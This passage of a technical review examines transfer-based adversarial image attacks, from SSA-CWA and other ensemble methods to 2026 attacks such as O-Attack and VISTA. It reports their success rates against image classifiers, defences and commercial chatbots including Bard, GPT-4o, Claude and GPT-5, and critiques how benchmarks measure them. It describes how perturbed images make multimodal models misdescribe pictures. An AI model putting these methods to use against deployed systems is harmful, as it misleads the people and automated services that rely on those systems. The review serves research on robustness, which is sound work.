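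| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 from the contest | 5 | 14 standard models, 3 adversarially trained |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 that all victims classify correctly | 10 | The same 10, plus 15 others |

The 2026 benchmark covers the newest attacks and the widest range of defences. BlackboxBench and TA-Bench provide better evidence on whether an attack's lead depends on the surrogate model. If an attack does well in all three, its success is less likely to depend on one benchmark's protocol.

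### What a sound report should state

A report of a transfer attack should give enough detail for a reader to recalculate the success rate and repeat the test:

- the photographs, how the researchers chose them, and each victim's error rate on the unaltered versions
- the exact weights of every surrogate and victim, with the surrogates left out of any average
- results for each victim, including models with different architectures and training from the surrogates
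- the perturbation limit, results at one or more smaller limits, and evidence from human viewers if the report calls the changes imperceptible
- the number of gradients and the running time per image, along with a strong baseline that had the same resources
- the file format of the finished images and any resizing or cropping by the victim
- the margin of error and, for random attacks, the variation between runs
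- targeted results after enough iterations for the attack to succeed on its own surrogate

For example, Wang, Zheng and colleagues' result for OPS on one victim could read: "With epsilon at 4/255 and a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten iterations of OPS fooled a standard Swin-B on 65 of 500 photographs that both models had classified correctly. The success rate was 13.0%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points." This rate is lower than the attack's 91.2% average in the 2026 benchmark, but a reader can tell what it measures.

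## How high are SSA-CWA's success rates, and how far do they depend on the surrogates?

In its original tests, SSA-CWA fooled most standard image classifiers more than 99% of the time. It also fooled adversarially trained models far more often than earlier ensemble attacks did, but that result depended heavily on two of the six surrogates being adversarially trained themselves. In a later benchmark with four ordinary convolutional networks as surrogates, CWA without SSA did worse than plain averaging.

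### The original tests

Chen and colleagues used the 1,000 contest photographs, with epsilon at 16/255 and ten iterations. Their six surrogates were four normally trained ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained XCiT-S12, which is a small vision transformer. The 31 victim models included 16 that were normally trained, eight that were adversarially trained and seven with other defences.

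SSA-CWA succeeded more than 99% of the time on most of the normally trained models. It also reached 100% on four of the seven other defences and 97.5% on DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean the input before classifying it.

The defence results are less impressive than they look, partly because six of the seven defences protect a ResNet-50, an architecture that appears twice among the surrogates. Even iterative FGSM, usually the weakest transfer attack, succeeded 95.8% to 97.0% of the time on the four defences where SSA-CWA reached 100%. On DiffPure, iterative FGSM reached 68.5% and MI-FGSM 76.0%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain ensemble that also included a ResNet-50 fooled DiffPure only 20.6% of the time. The two tests probably used different DiffPure settings or different classifiers behind it.

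HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image, is a better test because it protects an Inception-ResNet v2, which was not among the surrogates. SSA-CWA fooled it 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% for SSA alone and 76.2% for MI-FGSM.

### What the adversarially trained surrogates add

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the four ordinary ResNets as surrogates. Each cell below gives the result with those four, followed by the result with all six surrogates. MI-CWA is CWA with momentum but without SSA.

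| Adversarially trained victim | MI-FGSM | MI-CWA | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 55.2% → 55.9% | 60.3% → 89.6% | 78.2% → 92.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.6% → 42.5% | 38.2% → 79.1% | 59.9% → 84.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.1% → 37.4% | 35.7% → 73.6% | 40.3% → 66.8% |
| XCiT-L12 | 16.3% → 19.8% | 18.2% → 71.7% | 22.6% → 59.4% |

The two extra surrogates hardly helped MI-FGSM but raised MI-CWA's success rate by 29 to 54 points. CWA therefore makes much better use of a relevant surrogate. Without one in the ensemble, its advantage over MI-FGSM on these four victim models is at most about five points.

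This pattern fits the earlier explanation that CWA works largely by scaling every surrogate's gradient to the same length, which gives the adversarially trained surrogates more influence.

The victims also resemble these surrogates closely. Of the eight adversarially trained victims, four are ResNets and two are larger versions of the XCiT surrogate. An attacker could choose surrogates in the same way if they knew the victim was adversarially trained, but might not if they knew nothing about it.

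When the attack uses all six surrogates, adding SSA to CWA raises success on the two Inception networks but lowers it by 7 points on the ResNet-50 and 12 on XCiT-L12. One possible reason is that CWA alone fits the adversarially trained surrogates very closely, which helps against similar models. SSA's altered copies would loosen that fit, which helps against less similar ones.

Errors on unaltered photographs don't explain the main result. The lowest rates in the tests are consistent with XCiT-L12 misclassifying about 12% of the photographs before any attack. If it does, SSA-CWA causes it to misclassify about 12% of the photographs it originally got right when the surrogates are the four ResNets, and 54% when all six surrogates are used.

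### How much comes from SSA?

The test with four ResNets also shows how much CWA adds to SSA. In another test, Chen and colleagues used three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152, the same four surrogates as in Dong and colleagues' 2017 work. The table averages the published results for both sets of surrogates.

| Surrogates | Victims | MI-CWA | SSA | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNets | 13 convolutional networks | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
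| | Three vision transformers | 53.1% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| | Eight adversarially trained models | 36.7% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| Three Inception types and a ResNet | 13 convolutional networks | 90.4% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| | Three vision transformers | 57.9% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| | Eight adversarially trained models | 37.3% | 48.1% | 46.6% |

With the four ResNets as surrogates, adding CWA to SSA raised success rates on convolutional victims but lowered them, in some cases only slightly, on all three transformers and seven of the eight adversarially trained models. Chen and colleagues describe SSA-CWA as superior to the other attacks in this test, but that is true only for some victims.

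MI-CWA's success rates against adversarially trained models overstate the attack's effect. With the four ResNets as surrogates, single-step FGSM averaged about 36% on the same eight models, only one percentage point below MI-CWA. Much of both averages must come from photographs that the models misclassified before any attack.

The results for ViT-B/16, one of the three transformers, show that testing with only one set of surrogates can mislead. With all six surrogates, an attack combining CWA's trial steps with momentum scored almost 30 points higher than MI-FGSM's 59.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute such gains to having a similar surrogate, in this case presumably the small XCiT transformer. Without the two adversarially trained surrogates, the same attack scored 48.8%, below MI-FGSM's 52.9%.

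SSA-CWA did very badly against one defence, NRP, which cleans images with a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. With the four ResNets as surrogates, iterative FGSM fooled NRP 90.4% of the time, SSA 73.2% and SSA-CWA only 36.0%, even though the stronger attacks transfer better between classifiers. The purifying network may be better at recognising the larger and more regular perturbations that these attacks produce.

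Chen and colleagues also tested MI-CWA with four closely related surrogates, all VGG networks. It fooled DenseNet-121 on 94.5% of images, ResNet-50 on 94.3% and ResNet-152 on 81.5%. These rates are high for such similar surrogates, but all the victims were convolutional networks, the group on which CWA did best in the other tests.

### A smaller perturbation limit

SSA-CWA's success rates fall sharply when the attacker can change each pixel value by only four levels. With all six surrogates, they dropped from 97.5% to 33.2% against DiffPure and from 98.7% to 33.5% against HGD. TI, the older attack that blurs the gradient, did better against DiffPure, at 40.4%.

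These are the averages for the 16 normally trained victims at 4/255, along with the number of gradients that each attack computes with six surrogates:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 60 | 52.4% |
| SSA | 1,200 | 57.2% |
| MI-CWA | 120 | 59.1% |
| SSA-CWA | 1,260 | 62.1% |
| DI | 60 | 62.4% |
| VMI-CWA | 1,260 | 65.2% |

DI, which only resizes and pads the image at random, matched SSA-CWA while computing one twenty-first as many gradients. It beat SSA-CWA by 14 points on Swin-S and 16 points on MaxViT-T. VMI-CWA, which combines CWA with the gradient correction from VMI-FGSM, had the highest average success rate.

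The settings may have put CWA and SSA at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues say they changed only epsilon. If so, each CWA iteration still moved every pixel by 3.2 of the 4 levels allowed, and SSA's standard noise level of 16 was four times the limit. A fair comparison would require tuning every attack for the smaller perturbation.

On the adversarially trained models, MI-CWA averaged 35.8% and SSA-CWA 35.3% at this limit. Single-step FGSM averaged 25.4%, and errors on unaltered images probably inflate all three figures.

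### The object-detection patch

CWA's largest advantage over plain averaging came on a different task, hiding people from object detectors with a patch. The patch is a printed picture, so the attacker can change its pixels freely instead of keeping them within epsilon of an original. Chen and colleagues combined CWA with Adam, a standard optimiser for such patches, without SSA.

The patches were tested on eight detectors, including the two surrogates, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. The table gives mean average precision, so lower scores mean stronger attacks.

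| Patch optimised on | All eight detectors | Six detectors that weren't surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 51.34 | 54.86 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 36.10 | 41.11 |
| Both, plain averaging of losses | 31.48 | 37.42 |
| Both, CWA | 9.85 | 12.40 |

Most of the advantage remains when the surrogates are excluded, so it does transfer, but how much depends on the victim model. CWA lowered the score on YOLOv4 from 47.22 to 11.07 and on Faster R-CNN from 34.41 to 14.41. On SSD, a detector with a different design from the YOLO family, the score fell only from 35.04 to 25.56.

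The patch from plain averaging looked much like the one optimised on YOLOv5 alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5 dominated the average because it was easier to attack, while CWA used both detectors. Here too, most of the gain could come from giving the surrogates equal influence, whether or not their gradients come to agree.

### The 2026 benchmark of ensemble attacks

Wang and colleagues tested ensemble attacks with four ordinary convolutional networks as surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. Their benchmark doesn't combine methods from different categories, so it includes CWA but not SSA-CWA. The last column below leaves out the four surrogates.

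| Attack | All 13 | Four transformers | Five defences | Nine without the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWA | 59.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| MBA | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 63.0% |

CWA did worse than plain averaging on all four transformers. It did better on only two of the nine victims that weren't surrogates, the adversarially trained model and NRP, and by no more than about two points. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on NRP, so the two tests may have used different versions of that defence.

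MBA (more Bayesian attack) clearly leads. It fine-tunes a surrogate once and uses the result to estimate a probability distribution over model parameters. It then samples many slightly different models from this distribution and attacks their average loss. The other attacks in the table differ mainly in how they combine a fixed set of surrogates, whereas MBA changes the set itself. Ghost Networks also creates variants of a surrogate, by randomly dropping connections, but its success rate averaged only 43.9% over all 13 models and defences.

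In the benchmark's table, SVRE, CWA and SMER do worse than equal-weight averaging, although Wang and colleagues call averaging suboptimal and state that these three methods and AdaEA outperform it. AdaEA does lead, but only by 0.3 points over all 13 models and by 0.4 over the nine that were not surrogates. These differences are too small to support a general recommendation.

The small differences also contrast with the original papers' results. Tang and colleagues reported that SMER beat recent ensemble attacks by a significant margin, especially when surrogates and victims had different architectures. In their tests it beat plain averaging by ten points on transformers, but two of the four surrogates were transformers. In the benchmark, which had no transformer surrogates, SMER's lead on transformers was less than a point. Like CWA, SMER gives the surrogates' gradients equal scale, which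 seems to help most when at least one surrogate resembles the victim.

### Why do the two sets of results differ?

The lack of an adversarially trained surrogate and the choice of victims each explain part of CWA's poor showing. Once the four surrogates are left out, the benchmark has no ordinary convolutional victims, the kind of model on which CWA did best in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Their test with four ResNets as surrogates is consistent with the benchmark, since MI-CWA averaged 53.1% on the three transformers while MI-FGSM averaged 58.3%.

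The benchmark's gap on transformers is much wider, at almost 15 points, so something else is probably involved. CWA fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate only 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for VGG-16 and 100% for the other two surrogates. Plain averaging succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on all four, so CWA, which could compute ResNet-50's gradients, should have fooled it almost every time too.

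CWA takes a trial step on each surrogate in turn. If the benchmark visited them in the order it lists them, the ResNet-50 came first, and the large steps along the other three gradients may have overwritten its contribution. Reversing the order, or randomizing it at each iteration, would test this. The benchmark may also have used different step sizes from Chen and colleagues.

Another difference is SSA, which the benchmark tests with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. Its average success rate on the same nine victims is 59.6%, which is 7 points above plain averaging with four surrogates and 16 above CWA. The comparison isn't equal, because SSA computes 200 gradients and a plain ensemble of four computes 40. But VMI-FGSM also computes about 200 on ResNet-50 alone and averages only 43.4%. In this setting, transforming the image helped more than adding three convolutional surrogates.

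Two other studies suggest how much the result depends on the set of models. *RAID* ran a plain ensemble attack against seven detectors of AI-generated images, then tested the altered images on five detectors not used in the attack. With epsilon at 16/255, the attack reduced a standard measure of how well detectors separate real images from generated ones by 20.0% for one detector and 81.1% for another. Its tests of more elaborate ensemble attacks only partly confirmed the earlier finding that plain averaging does at least as well.

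*TransferBreaker* (2026) tested MI-CWA on speech recognition with six surrogates that were all snapshots from one training run. Compared with an attack on a single surrogate, MI-CWA added only two to three percentage points to the rate of wrongly transcribed words and needed about twelve times the gradient computation. The victim's defence against transfer may explain part of this small gain, but six snapshots of one model also vary much less than six separately trained models.

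### Scaling to 64 surrogates

Liu and colleagues tested much larger ensembles. They chose 64 classifiers from public model libraries and ran SSA-CWA on random selections of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of them. They then tested the attacks on seven other classifiers, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts.

Their attack was targeted, which makes success much harder than in the tests above. They tried to make the victim models label 100 of the contest photographs as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird, with epsilon at 8/255 and 40 iterations.

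The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of surrogates doubled. They describe this with the formula

$$\mathrm{ASR} = a \log n + C$$

where $n$ is the number of surrogates. $C$ is the expected success rate with a single surrogate, and $a$ sets how quickly success rises. By their account, $a$ depends on the victim's architecture for any given target label, while $C$ also depends on the attack's settings. The largest ensembles raised success against ordinary classifiers by more than 30 points.

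Each doubling of the number of surrogates brings the same gain but requires more computation than the one before. With SSA-CWA, the first doubling adds 800 gradients per image, and the last, from 32 surrogates to 64, adds 25,600.

Adding SSA to CWA raised the success rate of images aimed at "ship" from 36% to 62% on Swin-v2, from 53% to 62% on ConvNeXt and from 66% to 77% on ResNeXt-50. The gain was largest on Swin-v2, the only transformer of the three, which is consistent with the earlier finding that SSA helps more than CWA against transformers.

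Success with SVRE also rose in a roughly straight line on the logarithmic scale, so the formula is not specific to CWA. Success with MI-FGSM, whose averaged gradient shrinks in large ensembles, increased too, but not in a straight line.

### Does success follow a logarithm?

The formula can't hold for every $n$, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with one surrogate and gains 12 points with every doubling. It would reach 82% with 64 surrogates, 94% with 128 and 106% with 256.

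Liu and colleagues reduced epsilon to 2/255 in their untargeted tests because the success rate would otherwise have quickly reached 100% and levelled off. The straight line therefore describes the middle part of a curve that must flatten as it approaches 100%.

An S-shaped curve that never exceeds 100% would look similar over the range they tested. The figures below are invented. They compare a straight line with a logistic curve, a common S-shaped curve, that agrees with it at 1 and 64 surrogates:

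| Surrogates | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 28% |
| 16 | 58% | 57% |
| 64 | 82% | 82% |
| 256 | 106% | 94% |

Up to 64 surrogates, the two curves differ by at most about six percentage points, at $n = 4$. Judging by the published fitting errors, the measured rates typically lay 5 to 6 points from the fitted lines. With only 100 photographs, chance would produce a typical error of 5 points for a success rate near 50%. The data therefore fit the logarithmic formula reasonably well, but they can't rule out an S-shaped curve. The two predict very different rates for larger ensembles.

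### Is the loss falling exponentially?

Liu and colleagues also measured the victims' cross-entropy loss for the target label, which falls as an attack gets stronger. They state that it "decreases exponentially" with the number of surrogates. Their plots don't support this. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step along it is a doubling of $n$, and they fit the loss with straight lines. Such a line means that the loss falls by a fixed amount with each doubling:

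$$L = A - B \log_2 n$$

This decline is logarithmic, which is far slower than exponential. If the loss is 8 with one surrogate and 7 with two, the formula gives 2 with 64 surrogates. In an exponential decline, every added surrogate would multiply the loss by the same factor, here 7/8, and the loss with 64 surrogates would be about 0.002.

The number of surrogates must grow exponentially for the loss to fall at a steady rate. The logarithmic formula can't hold indefinitely, because cross-entropy can't be negative and the predicted loss in this example would reach zero at 256 surrogates.

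### What the theory assumes

The mathematical part of the scaling study compares two images: $\hat x$, which has the lowest average loss on the $n$ surrogates, and $x^*$, which has the lowest average loss on all possible models. It predicts that if the surrogates are independent random samples of those models, then for large $n$ the extra loss from using $\hat x$ instead of $x^*$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, rather than logarithmically or exponentially.

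For cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues derive a more specific form:

$$L(\hat x) - L(x^*) \approx \frac{D}{2n}$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values in the image, which is 150,528 at the size used. With 64 surrogates, the formula gives an extra loss of 1,176, while the measured losses ranged from about 0 to 10. The extra loss falls below 1 only with more than 75,000 surrogates, so the formula can't explain results with 64 or fewer.

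Its derivation also relies on an identity from statistics that relates the variation in gradients to the curvature of the loss. That identity normally holds when the data come from the model being fitted, but in an attack the target label is fixed and the models vary, so there is no reason to expect it to hold. The proof further assumes that the gradients are zero at the best images, which may not be true if these images lie at the edge of the perturbation limit.

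The assumption of independent surrogates matters most in practice. The 64 classifiers include seven VGG networks, eight RegNets and five ResNets, and nearly all were trained on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't meet the assumption and describe the theorems only as a sign that the attack converges.

A simple calculation shows what dependence can do. If the random errors in any two surrogates' gradients have a correlation of $r$, averaging $n$ of them reduces the error only as much as averaging

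$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.1$, 64 surrogates are worth about nine independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only ten. With $r = 0.03$, 64 are worth about 22. More surrogates of the same kinds can't remove an error that they all share.

Shared features can also help the attacker. Like the surrogates, the victims in the main test were ImageNet classifiers, so a pattern common to all 64 surrogates was likely to affect them. A victim with different training data is a harder test of whether the gains generalise.

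### Defended classifiers

Liu and colleagues used the same 64 ordinary classifiers to attack six defended ones. Between the smallest and largest ensembles, the targeted success rate rose by more than 70 points against HGD, more than 30 against DiffPure and more than 20 against adversarially trained models. It showed a similar upward trend against the other two defences, which reduce the number of possible pixel values or compress the image as a JPEG.

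These gains are stronger evidence than equal gains in an untargeted test, because a victim model's ordinary mistakes rarely match the attacker's chosen label. The attack also achieved them without an adversarially trained surrogate, which makes it more realistic when the attacker doesn't know how the victim is defended.

However, the scaling study's two adversarially trained victims, an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2, use early versions of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also attacked these two kinds of model. With four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, their untargeted version of SSA-CWA succeeded 78.2% and 59.9% of the time on these two, but between 22.6% and 50.7% on the six others. The scaling study therefore shows that large ensembles weaken some forms of adversarial training, but its evidence does not support the broader claim that they can "break" adversarial training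 in general.

### Open multimodal models

The researchers also showed the altered images to three open models that take pictures and text as input: LLaVA-v1.5-7b, DeepSeek-VL-7b and Phi-3-vision. These models answer in sentences, so GPT-4 judged whether each description stated that the target object was present. If a description mentioned noise or poor image quality, the attack counted as a failure even if it named the wrong object.

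With few surrogates, the attacks almost always failed on all three models. Success then rose with the logarithm of $n$, but much faster on some models than on others, and it varied a lot between target labels. Success rates stayed below those for ordinary classifiers. Phi-3-vision was the hardest to attack despite being the smallest of the three, so a larger model is not necessarily more robust.

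Changing the kind of surrogate produced better results. Liu and colleagues replaced the 64 classifiers with 12 versions of CLIP and moved the image's internal representation towards that of a picture of the target. Multimodal models often use CLIP or a similar network to process images, so these surrogates are more similar to the victim models. The rates below are averages over the five target labels. They use a looser test, which counts any description that mentions the target as a success, even if it also mentions noise.

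| Open model | Epsilon 8/255 | Epsilon 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 90B | 38.0% | 79.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 38.8% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 43.6% | 83.8% |

Doubling epsilon roughly doubled the success rate. Success also depended on the target label. At an epsilon of 8/255, Llama-3.2's responses mentioned a cat for 48% of the images aimed at "cat" but a car for only 21% of those aimed at "car". Under the stricter test, success rates at this epsilon were about ten percentage points lower.

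A full evaluation would also count how often a model mentions the target when it describes the original photograph. Birds make up about 6% of ImageNet's categories, and a street scene may contain a car even if it is labeled as something else. Subtracting this baseline rate from the attack's success rate would measure the attack's effect.

As the number of surrogates grew, the perturbations looked more like the target. At an extreme perturbation limit (epsilon) of 64/255, the altered images showed recognisable fur for cats, tyres for cars and antlers for deer. This supports the idea that large ensembles find features shared by many models instead of quirks of a few. It also raises a question about what counts as a successful attack, because if a person can see a faint cat in the picture too, a model that mentions one is not simply making a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe the task as turning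 into image generation as epsilon increases. Asking people to describe the images altered at 16/255 would show how much of the success at that limit comes from changes that only the models detect.

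## Do these attacks work on commercial models that read images?

Transfer-based attacks work on commercial chatbots, but their success rate depends on the victim model and on how researchers score its answers. In 2023, SSA-CWA made Google's Bard misidentify the main object in 22 of 100 photographs. By 2026, later attacks could make GPT-5 describe an altered photograph as a different scene of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time under a lenient score. In another test with a stricter score, the best attack succeeded on the newer GPT-5.6 Luna only 12% of the time.

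### From class labels to image representations

A chatbot that reads images answers in free-form text, so the attacker has no fixed list of labels and no classification loss to raise. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model then writes an answer based on the embedding. The attacker can target the encoder alone.

CLIP is a convenient surrogate because it is trained to place a picture's embedding close to that of a matching caption. The embedding therefore reflects what the picture shows, not just which of a thousand labels fits it best. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their encoders, but encoders trained on similar pictures and captions probably learn many of the same features, as classifiers do.

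Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, used SSA-CWA to push the altered image's embedding away from the original's:

$$\max_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|f_i(x') - f_i(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is surrogate encoder $i$. At the start $x'$ equals $x$, so the distance and its gradient are both zero and an ordinary gradient step has no direction. SSA avoids this because its noisy copies already differ from the original.

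Another attack targeted whole open models, including their language models, by raising the probability of a chosen wrong sentence. Lowering the probability of one correct sentence would not be enough, because a picture has many correct descriptions and the model could give another.

A targeted attack on the encoders moves the embedding towards that of a target picture $x_{tar}$, usually by raising the average cosine similarity:

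$$\max_{x'} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(f_i(x'), f_i(x_{tar})\right)$$

The two objectives can lead to very different images. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, with the original at (1, 0) and the target at (0.6, 0.8). An altered image at (0, −1) is at a squared distance of 2 from the original, but its cosine with the target is −0.8. An image at (0.8, 0.6) is at a squared distance of only 0.4 from the original, yet its cosine with the target is 0.96. The first image might make a chatbot describe the wrong object, but probably not the object the attacker wanted.

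### The tests on Bard

Chen and colleagues ran the first of these tests when they introduced CWA. They took 100 of the contest photographs and used the image encoders of a ViT, CLIP and BLIP-2, an open model that describes pictures. They separately counted wrong descriptions, refusals and cases of "blindness", in which Bard failed to see the image.

| Bard's failure | SSA at 16/255 | SSA-CWA at 16/255 | SSA at 32/255 | SSA-CWA at 32/255 |
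|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | about 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Blindness | 16% | 27% | 36% | 38% |
| Refusal | 2% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

The 4% follows from the reported eight-point rise in wrong descriptions with SSA-CWA. Adding CWA helped at both perturbation limits, but eight points is only eight photographs. The definition of success matters more, since at 16/255 SSA-CWA caused some kind of failure on 43% of the images but a wrong description on only 12%.

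In the follow-up study, Dong and colleagues kept the three encoders and the limit of 16/255 but ran SSA-CWA for 500 iterations instead of ten. With SSA's usual 20 copies, that takes about 31,500 gradients per image, compared with 630 in the earlier test. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, so mistakes about colour, number or background didn't count. The attack on the encoders succeeded 22% of the time, and Bard rejected another 5% of the images. The attack that used whole open models succeeded 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do.

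More iterations may explain part of the rise from 12% to 22%, but the two studies drew their photographs at random and may have used different versions of Bard.

Using several encoders seems to have helped. On 20 of the photographs, attacks using one encoder succeeded at most 5% of the time, those using two succeeded 10% to 15% of the time, and those using all three succeeded 20% of the time. Each image counts for five percentage points, so the differences between pairs mean little. The images that fooled Bard still fooled it when the researchers reworded the request for a description.

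They then showed the same 100 altered images to three other chatbots:

| Chatbot | Wrong main object | Rejected | Wrong on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4V described a snail as a face or figure, and ERNIE Bot described a cup of coffee as a watch. The last column shows that few of these errors would have occurred without the attack.

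Bing Chat rejected 30 images after detecting noise in them, which largely explains why it looks almost as robust as Bard. It was wrong about 26 of the 70 images it described, or 37%. GPT-4V rejected none and gave vague descriptions, which Dong and colleagues consider a reason for its higher error rate. A refusal may be harmless when someone is chatting about a picture but a serious problem for an automatic system that must process every image.

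### Over 90% on GPT-4o?

The highest reported success rates for SSA-CWA come from the scaling study by Liu and colleagues. The study also tested six commercial models with the images built using 12 versions of CLIP. As with the open models, the table averages the results over the five target labels and uses the looser test, which accepts any description that mentions the target.

| Commercial model | Epsilon 8/255 | Epsilon 16/255 | Range across targets at 16/255 |
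|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 85.6% | 52% to 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 85.8% | 55% to 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% | 73.2% | 42% to 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 77.8% | 50% to 92% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 46.8% | 84.2% | 53% to 95% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 57.8% | 86.4% | 54% to 98% |

The headline success rate of over 90% against GPT-4o holds for cats, birds and ships, but the rate is just under 90% for deer and only 52% for cars. Cars were the hardest target for every model.

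Success rates depend on the perturbation limit, epsilon, and on the test used to judge success. Halving epsilon roughly halved the average rate on most models. Under the stricter test, where descriptions of a visibly corrupted image don't count as successes, Liu and colleagues report success rates above 30% for most targets at an epsilon of 8/255.

Liu and colleagues also describe their success rate as 40% higher than in earlier attacks on commercial models, citing the Bard study. But the two studies measured success differently. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chatbot misidentified the main object, while Liu and colleagues counted any mention of a chosen object. If the chosen object was a cat, a reply that correctly described a castle but added a cat would count as a success only under Liu and colleagues' measure. The studies also attacked different models, so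 the comparison can't show how much the extra encoders helped.

### Matching crops and patches

Most newer attacks target whole scenes instead of single categories. A typical test pairs each contest photograph with an unrelated one from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The attack alters the contest photograph to try to make the victim model describe the MSCOCO photograph instead.

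*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which takes random crops of the image and moves their embeddings towards the target's. Cropping is a spatial transformation, like the resizing and warping that worked well against classifiers. The paper's title gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack worked much less often on Claude. In one comparison of surrogate ensembles, it succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o, 76% on Gemini 2.0 and 17% on Claude 3.5.

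FOA-Attack (feature optimal alignment) builds on this approach. It matches the overall embeddings, but also compares the representations of small patches and pairs similar patches in the altered and target images. It usually does slightly better than M-Attack in the tests below.

X-Transfer, also from 2025, uses image augmentation and an ensemble of surrogates. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, reimplemented it and measured success rates of 0% to 1% on seven commercial models. This result is hard to trust because their published distortion figure for X-Transfer corresponds to a root-mean-square change of nearly 60 levels per pixel value, which is impossible if no value changes by more than 16. The images may have exceeded the limit, or the reimplementation may have been faulty.

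### The 2026 attacks

In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models. Their attack, O-Attack, uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. It makes three main changes:

- It compares embeddings from several late layers of each encoder, not just the last one. The researchers found that some earlier layers resembled the victims' layers more closely than the final layer did.
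- It randomly switches off parts of the encoders, and increases the amount as the attack proceeds, so that each iteration uses slightly different surrogates.
- It seeks a high average similarity to the target with little variation between encoders and altered copies.

The last change amounts to maximising $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean similarity across encoders, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\lambda$ is a weight. Two encoders with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as two with 0.5 each, but the second pair scores higher because its variance is zero. MEF favours a similar combination of high mean and low variance among neighbouring images.

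On six of the ten models, M-Attack had an average success rate of 39.7%. O-Attack reached 59.8% with the consensus objective alone, 71.2% with the late layers added and 81.4% with all three parts. Using varied copies of the image also helped, as it did against classifiers. Raising the number of crops per iteration from three to ten increased the success rate from 71.7% to 81.4% and the time per image from 86 to 245 seconds. Lowering the perturbation limit to 8/255 reduced the average success rate to 47.7%.

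These images also disrupted tasks other than description. Nie and colleagues found that the six models' average accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The attacker had optimised the images only to resemble another scene, without using the questions.

Two other attacks concentrate on particular regions of the image. SAGA (Kwak and colleagues) uses an open model's attention to find the regions that matter most when it writes a caption, then alters those regions in stages. VISTA, from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), covers parts of the image, measures how an open model's answers change, and then focuses the perturbation on the sensitive parts.

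VISTA's main version never queries the victim while building the image. It uses eight surrogate encoders, and its results cover 100 pairs of photographs with epsilon at 16/255:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA | 93% | 81% | 64% |

VISTA's main gain was on Claude, where it succeeded more than three times as often as the next-best attack. Its 93% on GPT-5 was no better than M-Attack's rate. A second version, which sends the victim model 121 queries per image to find the regions the model is sensitive to, raised the three rates to 97%, 85% and 70%.

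Region guidance seems to matter for some target models and hardly at all for others. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed it from the version that uses queries, success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 85% to 83% on Gemini. Kwak and colleagues found a similarly small effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where SAGA succeeded 49% of the time when it altered the regions with the most attention and 46% when it altered those with the least. FOA-Attack succeeded 35% of the time on that model, so most of SAGA's lead there must come from something other than its choice of regions.

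### Is SSA-CWA still a baseline?

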